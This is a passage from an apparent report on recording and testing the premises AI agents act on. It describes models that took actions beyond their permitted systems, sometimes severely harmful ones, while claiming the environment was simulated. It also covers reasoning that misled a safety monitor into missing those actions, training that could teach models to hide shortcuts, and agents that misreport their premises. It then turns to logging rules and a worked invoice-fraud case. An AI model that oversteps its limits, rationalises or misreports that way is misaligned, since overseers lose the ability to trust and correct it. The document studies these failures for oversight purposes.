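A replay is a simulation, so a model that says it is in one and attacks is right about its situation, and its behaviour may not carry over to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Suspicion can also make a model behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues think Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't attack, may have done well partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

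The unedited part of the transcript also affects what the model does. Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 could touch only the systems its task named. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. A replay that starts late in a run may therefore measure the model's tendency to continue what it was doing as much as its reliance on a premise. This could help explain why one line just before the decision stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, while 16 edits to a summary did not in AISI's. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same incident.

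A single edit may also do more than its author intends. The banner that restrained Opus 4.7 included both a statement that the model lacked permission and an instruction to stay out, and either could have caused the effect. Writing a conclusion into a model's reasoning shows what the model does after reaching that conclusion, but not whether it would reach it unaided. Even a neutral insertion raised the internal research model's rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%.

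Finally, replays measure how often a model tends to do something, but they can't explain a single run with certainty. In July, it seemed reassuring that the internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. But it stopped in only 5.5% of replays that ran for up to ten actions from that point. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same bias affected every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

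Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and that replays are sensitive to how the experimenter sets them up. Those are fair reasons for caution about the exact rates, particularly as language models graded most of the results. But that experience is a weak reason to prefer the model's own account when the question is only whether a decision depended on a premise. Relying on that account led to the mistaken conclusion in July.

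### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. Anthropic used two such tools. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a descriptive paragraph. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word.

During the incident, 234 of Mythos 5's actions came with reasoning that explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description referred to a real page that had just loaded. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens also found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text, although the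 sentences themselves contained no such hedges.

These results suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive. The autoencoder's output can include invented details, and the T-lens is limited to single words. A model can also encode an idea without believing it. For example, a model that reads a convincing web page might represent the possibility that the page is real and then reject it.

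The tools also found apparent rationalisation in 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. In some descriptions, the model was building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so these descriptions may only summarise the text.

Finding no hidden doubt in a model wouldn't rule out motivated reasoning. A commenter on Hua's post notes that interpretability tools might correctly show that a model had convinced itself it was in a simulation. Its statements would then match its activations, even though it had reached the belief because the belief was convenient.

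### Does written reasoning reflect what drives behaviour?

The replays suggest that the answer varies by model. A sentence inserted into the internal research model's reasoning determined whether it stopped, but Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise equally often no matter what it wrote about the target.

Anthropic's later tests illustrate how hard it is to tell the two cases apart by reading transcripts. Anthropic built simulated exercises that had no permitted solution and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. The models may have acted because they believed this, or they may have written it because they were going to act. The transcripts fit both explanations,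 and in these tests the statement was also largely true.

Training may have encouraged the habit. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on those grounds. The rate fell as training went on, and Anthropic found no definite cause for the bias. On a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, a version of the model with more training on respecting limits had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

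Training can also make reasoning less informative by changing what a model writes without changing what it does. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might only learn to stop mentioning them. Someone reading only the reasoning would see an improvement either way. Hollinsworth and colleagues report many incidents in which developers of leading models accidentally put training pressure on written reasoning.

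Biased reasoning can also mislead other readers. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour after the fact. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed but only about 1% when it was included, because the model's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. But the reasoning helped in the internal research model's case, where the monitor caught the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. The monitor would probably have missed it from the actions alone.

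## What would overseers have to record and test?

Neither an agent's actions nor its written reasoning reliably shows which premises it acted on, so overseers need records designed to capture those premises. Current rules mostly require only records of events.

### What current rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks, monitor a system after its sale and supervise its everyday use. For most systems, it doesn't specify which inputs the log must contain. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so the purchasing company may have no duty under Article 12.

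The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, for example by cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

These fields come close to recording a premise. Suppose a camera matches a passer-by to a wanted man. An investigator could find the image, the watchlist and the officers who confirmed the match. But if a court had cancelled the warrant a week earlier and nobody had updated the watchlist, every field would be accurate and the arrest would still depend on the false premise that the man was wanted.

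These duties were to start in August 2026 for many systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

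Two of the late standards concern logging. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. According to Zhao and colleagues, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage in September 2026 and prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval. The European standards body CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 in May 2027.

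VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 required details of errors, retries and fallbacks, and the context of each event. The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) lists outlying inputs, inputs outside the system's domain and possible attacks among the triggers for a log entry. The forged notice might not set off any of these triggers, because it looks like an ordinary supplier email.

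CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, lists changes in inputs and in measures of data quality among the events a log can record. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The purchasing agent would pass both checks, because it worked as designed and its purpose was to pay suppliers.

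Outside Europe's rules, the closest thing to a standard for agents is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) requires audit records to contain seven items at a minimum:

1. the agent's authenticated identity
2. the user or system it acts for, if any
3. the tool or resource it accesses
4. the action it requests and whether the system authorises it
5. the time and an identifier that links related records
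6. any security or risk status that influenced the decision
7. any later withdrawal of access, and the cause

A working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with AIMS. Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum fields in AIMS still omit an action's arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. A log that kept only the minimum fields would show that the agent made a payment, but not to which account. Security guidance from OWASP, a non-profit group, recommends logging such arguments. Draft templates from NIST, the US standards institute, cover models and datasets and leave whole AI systems to future work.

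*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, covers inputs more fully. It requires a hash of what each tool returned and has an optional field for the address of the tool's server.

| Rule or draft | Actions | Inputs | Origins | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, high-risk systems in general | relevant events | not specified | not specified | no |
| Article 12, remote biometric identification | each period of use | data that led to a match | the reference database | no, only who verified the match |
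| ISO/IEC 24970, as VDE and DIN describe it | yes | unusual inputs trigger an entry | links to data flows | no such requirement described |
| prEN 18229-1, draft | yes | changes in inputs and data quality | reference database, for biometrics | no |
| IETF minimum fields | yes, without arguments | no | no | no |
| Sharif | yes, with arguments as hashes | hashes only | server address, optional | no |

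None of these fields would show whether the company had verified the supplier's new account before paying. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log lists. A company that wants to enforce "no payment to a new account without a check" therefore has to record the check.

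### A fuller record of one decision

In the June version of the £48,000 payment, the agent took the account number from a note it had saved in March, but the log contained only a limit check and a payment. The table gives a fuller record of the same decision. Its dates, times and hash are invented.

| Field | Entry for the June payment | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | supplier 212 owns the account ending 4471; the company owes £48,000; nobody has already paid this invoice | finance department's template, plus any the agent adds |
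| Input received | full text of the memory note, added to the prompt at 10:02:38, hash 2f8a | harness, with a copy held by a second writer |
| Origin | derived from message 7731, an email from outside the company | harness |
| Date of the claim | 3 March; nobody has confirmed it since | harness |
| Derived from it | the memory note and this payment order | harness |
| Independent check | none | payment gateway |
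| Expiry | a new account needs a check before its first payment, then every twelve months | finance department's policy |

The table covers the origin of the account number. The other two premises would need the same fields, with the invoice, the delivery note and the payment history as their sources.

The company needs this record of the agent's premises before the payment, because a record made afterwards can only help explain the loss. Sharif proposes a similar rule for high-risk systems, which requires one record before any action that moves money and another reporting the result. The first record documents that the agent had permission to act, so the premises would have to be added to it.

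Overseers should not rely on the agent alone to list the premises. Every payment depends on who owns the receiving account, whether or not the agent mentions it. Finance staff can write the common premises once for each type of decision, and the agent can add any that are specific to the case.

Overseers would have to record, in the input field, the exact text that reached the model after any shortening by the harness. They would also have to log the harness's own memory lookups and document searches, including the query, the items returned and the text added to the prompt. A copy of the memory store can't replace these entries, because it can contain text that the agent never received. The log should include searches that find nothing, since an agent may make a payment because it found no fraud warning. CEN's draft allows for such entries, because it counts an expected change that doesn't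 happen as an event.

The claim's date shows how old the evidence is, but an ordinary action log doesn't record it. The company sets an expiry date to limit how long it will rely on a confirmation, and the right limit depends on the claim. A year may be reasonable for an account number, while a share price may be out of date within minutes. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that the claim will stay true until then, because the supplier could close the account the day after confirming it.

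The entry for the independent check has to identify who answered and how the company reached them. "Confirmed by telephone" could describe a call to the number printed on the forged notice.

### The £48,000 payment with the fuller record

With this record in place, the fraud would unfold differently:

1. In March, message 7731 arrives. The harness stores the text, hashes it and marks it as an outside email. The agent saves its note, which keeps the link to the message and the status "unconfirmed".
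2. In June, the harness fetches the note for the payment run and logs the text, the link and the status.
3. The agent requests the payment. The limit check passes, as before. The payment gateway finds no independent check of a new account and holds the £48,000.
4. A clerk calls the supplier on the number already on file. The supplier says it hasn't changed banks, and the company cancels the payment.

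Nothing in the record showed that the notice was false. The gateway stopped the payment because the field for the check was empty, and the supplier's answer exposed the fraud. The gateway has to enforce this rule outside the agent's control, because an agent that accepts the notice might see no reason to wait.

The fraud could still succeed in several ways.

| What goes wrong | What the record would show | What would make it harder |
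|---|---|---|
| An accomplice at the supplier confirms the notice | a completed check | an answer from the receiving bank |
| The clerk ticks the box without calling | a completed check | the telephone system's own list of calls |
| The criminal had already changed the number on file | a completed check, using a recently changed number | treating the telephone number as a premise too |
| The agent sends the money as a "refund", which has no template | no premise about the account | a template for every route by which money can leave |

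The company could follow its procedure perfectly and still reach the criminal if the criminal had already changed the telephone number on file. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 notices were forged, and calls wrongly confirmed 2% of the forgeries, or four. Suppose ten of the 200 forgers had first sent a notice of a new telephone number, which the company accepted. All ten would then confirm their own forgeries, and calls would wrongly confirm about four of the other 190, so about 14 forgeries would get through instead of four. If the company recorded the origin and date of each contact detail, the clerk would see that the number came from an unverified email in February and could use an older one.

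### Choosing which premises to check

A company can't telephone someone about every fact an agent uses. A rough estimate of what a check is worth is:

value of a check = *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *d* − *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the premise is false, *L* the loss if the agent acts on it, *r* the share of that loss the company could later undo, *d* the chance that the check exposes a false premise, and *c* the cost of the check, including delay. The table uses invented figures and a cost of £15 per check.

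| Premise | *p* | *L* | *r* | *d* | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier owns the new account | 2% | £48,000 | 0% | 98% | £926 |
| The customer asked the company to erase all her files | 0.5% | £12,000 | 0% | 95% | £42 |
| The sales figure in a draft budget is current | 10% | £5,000 | 98% | 90% | −£6 |
| The delivery address for £60 of paper is right | 1% | £60 | 50% | 90% | −£15 |

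The sales figure is the most likely of the four to be wrong, but someone can correct the draft budget that uses it. The request to erase files is much less likely to be false, but it is worth checking because nobody can restore the files. The formula works poorly for harms that are hard to price, such as a wrongful arrest. For those, it makes more sense to require a check whenever the action is irreversible.

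Past experience is a poor guide to *p* if someone may plant the premise. A company that has never received a forged notice might set the figure near zero, although anyone with an email account could send one. Asking who could have written or changed the source is safer. Any outsider can edit a public web page or send an email, fewer people can alter the company's contracts, and fewer still can alter the bank's customer file. A premise deserves more checks if outsiders can easily write to its source, even if there is no record of attacks.

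Attackers also adapt to the rule. If the company checks only payments above £5,000, a criminal can send twelve invoices for £4,000 each and still take £48,000. To prevent this, the company can apply the limit to the total of all payments that depend on the same premise. The fuller record lists everything derived from message 7731, so the gateway can add up those payments and require a check once the total passes £5,000. Checking a small random sample of the remaining premises would make the limit harder to exploit and give the company a better estimate of *p*.

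This approach also reduces checkers' workload. Zhao and colleagues warn that asking a person to approve every action may lead to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They would let one approval cover a defined batch of actions. Similarly, one careful check of the account could cover every payment to it until the check expires.

### Finding premises that nobody listed

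A template includes only the premises its author thought of. To find others, an investigator can use edited replay, rerunning a finished decision with one input changed at a time. If the decision changes and no premise in the template accounts for the change, the agent relied on a premise the template omits.

Suppose the template for payments omitted account ownership, and the agent listed only that the invoice matched an order and that the amount was within its limit. If the investigator replaced the March note with one that gave the old account, ending 3056, the agent would pay that account. The investigator would then add account ownership to the template, and the agent would have to list it for every later payment.

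Some premises aren't in any input, so an investigator can't test them by removing something. For example, an agent may assume that a supplier is still trading because nothing suggests otherwise. The investigator can test for this assumption by adding a notice that the supplier has gone into liquidation. Anthropic used this method to show that Claude Opus 4.7 was relying on the assumption that it had permission. The method can reveal only the assumptions that someone thinks to contradict, so a list of past mistakes is a good source of statements to add.

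The tests need enough runs to be informative. If removing an input changes the decision in none of 20 runs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Testing ten inputs separately at 20 runs each takes 200 runs, plus more for inputs that repeat the same claim and must be removed together. This is practical for a sample of important decisions, but not for every payment.

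### Withdrawing a source

Suppose the company learns on 20 June, after a payment has gone through, that message 7731 was forged. Someone marks the message as withdrawn and notes the reason and the time. The harness then follows the recorded links to everything that depends on the message.

| Item | Connection to message 7731 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Memory note about supplier 212 | copied the account number | block it from future runs |
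| Supplier's entry in the database | took its new account number from the message | suspend it until the supplier confirms the right one |
| June payment | used the note | ask the bank to recall the money |
| Payment scheduled for July | uses the database entry | stop it |
| Monthly report | lists the June invoice as settled | correct it |
| Payment to another supplier | the same run had read the message | rerun without the message to see whether anything changes |

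The company can act on the July payment immediately, but the June payment depends on how quickly the bank responds, so a review should start with decisions the company can still stop. Reruns help with the last row, where the message was present but may have had no effect. Staff should also search memory and databases for the number 4471, in case a copy lost its link.

A withdrawal is also a claim that someone could forge. A criminal might write, "Our notice of 3 March was fraudulent. Please use this account instead." The company can safely hold payments while it investigates the message, but it shouldn't pay the new account without verifying it. A hold still carries a risk, because a competitor or a prankster could use false withdrawals to delay genuine payments.

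### Testing the oversight

A company could set all this up and still not know whether it works. Zhao and colleagues have proposed but not yet run a test for claims about an agent's actions. They would plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole records and re-sign the shortened log. Auditors would score points for correct verdicts and for correctly answering "undecidable". The researchers would also count false accusations and time each check.

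Testers can adapt the design to premises by writing cases in matched pairs. In both cases of a pair, the agent receives the same claim in the same text by the same route and makes the same decision. The claim is true in one case and false in the other, and only outside sources, such as a simulated supplier or bank, give different answers. The cases should include mistaken and outdated claims as well as planted ones, and cover web pages, documents and memory as well as email. Each overseer sees one case from each pair and may use the same tools as on the job. In some pairs, no outside source answers, so the correct verdict is "undecidable".

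Overseers who read only the log serve as a control for matched pairs. By the same-records lemma, they should flag true and false premises equally often, apart from chance. If they flag false premises more often than chance would explain, the cases contain an accidental clue. Zhao and colleagues found an extreme example in their benchmark of agent configurations, where a rule based only on the order of declarations scored perfectly on one of six data sources. Real forgers do leave clues, such as misspelled domains, so a separate set of cases should measure how well overseers use them.

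Two figures matter most: the detection rate, which is the share of false premises that overseers flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of true ones they flag. These are possible results, all invented:

| Overseer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% |
| Reads only the log | 30% | 30% |
| Has the fuller record and can make outside checks | 90% | 5% |

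Combining misses and false alarms into one score can mislead, because a respectable score may reflect the mix of cases more than the overseer's ability. Many benchmarks use F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as either kind of error increases. A rule that flags everything has an F1 of 2*b* / (1 + *b*), where *b* is the share of cases that are bad. In the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues describe, this useless rule scored from 0.154 to 0.763 depending on the data source, corresponding to bad-case shares of about 8% and 62%.

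Half the premises in a matched test are false, but very few premises in ordinary work are false. The next table applies the best overseer's rates to 10,000 premises.

| Share of premises that are false | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

An overseer who does very well in the test could therefore raise mostly false alarms at work, as Leong's memory alarm would. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. It may be reasonable to make a phone call about each of 670 payments, but not to freeze 670 accounts.

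When false premises are rare, the false-alarm rate has to be very low, and overseers need to test many true premises to establish that it is. If they flag none of 300 true premises, the real rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, with one premise in a thousand false, only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. True cases are fairly easy to collect, because a company can use past decisions that later events confirmed. They should come from varied work, since overseers would learn little about other tasks from 300 near-copies of one invoice.

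The company should also run occasional drills on the live system. It could send its own agent a false notice naming a company-controlled account, so that any payment comes back. A drill can test the whole process, including whether an alarm stops the payment in time. Some drills should let the false claim spread through memory before the company withdraws it. Staff can then count how many of the dependent decisions the search found and how many unrelated ones it included. The people who write the drills should know the company's rules, because a real attacker may learn them.

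### Cost, delay, privacy and misreporting

Much of the recording takes little time. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That figure doesn't include outside checks, which can take a person several minutes. But a £15 call to check a £48,000 payment saves money on average if more than about one notice in 3,100 is forged. Cost is a much stronger objection to checking small or reversible decisions, so the company has to choose which decisions to check.

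Delay is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, calls failed to confirm 490 of 9,800 genuine changes, and those suppliers would have to wait for payment. The company can avoid most of the delay by checking a premise when it arrives. A call in March would leave three months to resolve any problem before the June payment. This doesn't help when the notice and the invoice arrive on the same day, which a fraudster has good reason to arrange. For a new account, the company may have to accept that checking will make some payments late.

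Keeping exact inputs conflicts with privacy, because they may include customers' messages or medical details. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record and requires hashes instead. Anyone who needs the text must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. When the law requires erasure, a marker replaces the record and gives the reason for the deletion.

Hashes alone would not be enough to check premises, and they may protect private data less than they seem to. A British account number has eight digits, so someone who knows the rest of a hashed entry can find the number by trying all 100 million possibilities on an ordinary computer. A more workable compromise is to keep the full text only for consequential decisions, limit who can read it and delete it when the risk of a dispute has passed. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that a second writer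 keep only the fields an auditor needs. The EU AI Act's minimum for biometric logs likewise includes the input data behind a match but not the faces of everyone who passed the camera.

Deleting records early is also risky, because some harm takes years to emerge. CEN's draft ties the retention period to how long it takes to identify irreversible harm and attribute it. A company that deletes the notice after six months may be unable to explain a loss it discovers in the seventh month.

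Finally, agents may misreport their premises. An agent could list "the supplier confirmed the account" when it had only read the notice, or omit a doubtful premise to avoid a delay. The fuller record limits the damage because the harness supplies the inputs and their origins, the gateway records the checks, and the finance department decides which premises every payment must list. If the agent claims that the supplier confirmed the account, the gateway will still have no record of a call.

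The premises the agent adds itself remain self-reports, so overseers should test a sample of them with reruns. They should also be careful about penalising agents for admitting that a premise is unverified. As with penalties on written reasoning, the agent might learn only to list fewer premises. A company could detect this by comparing the lists with the reruns. The lists would get shorter, but changing the same inputs would still change the agent's decisions.
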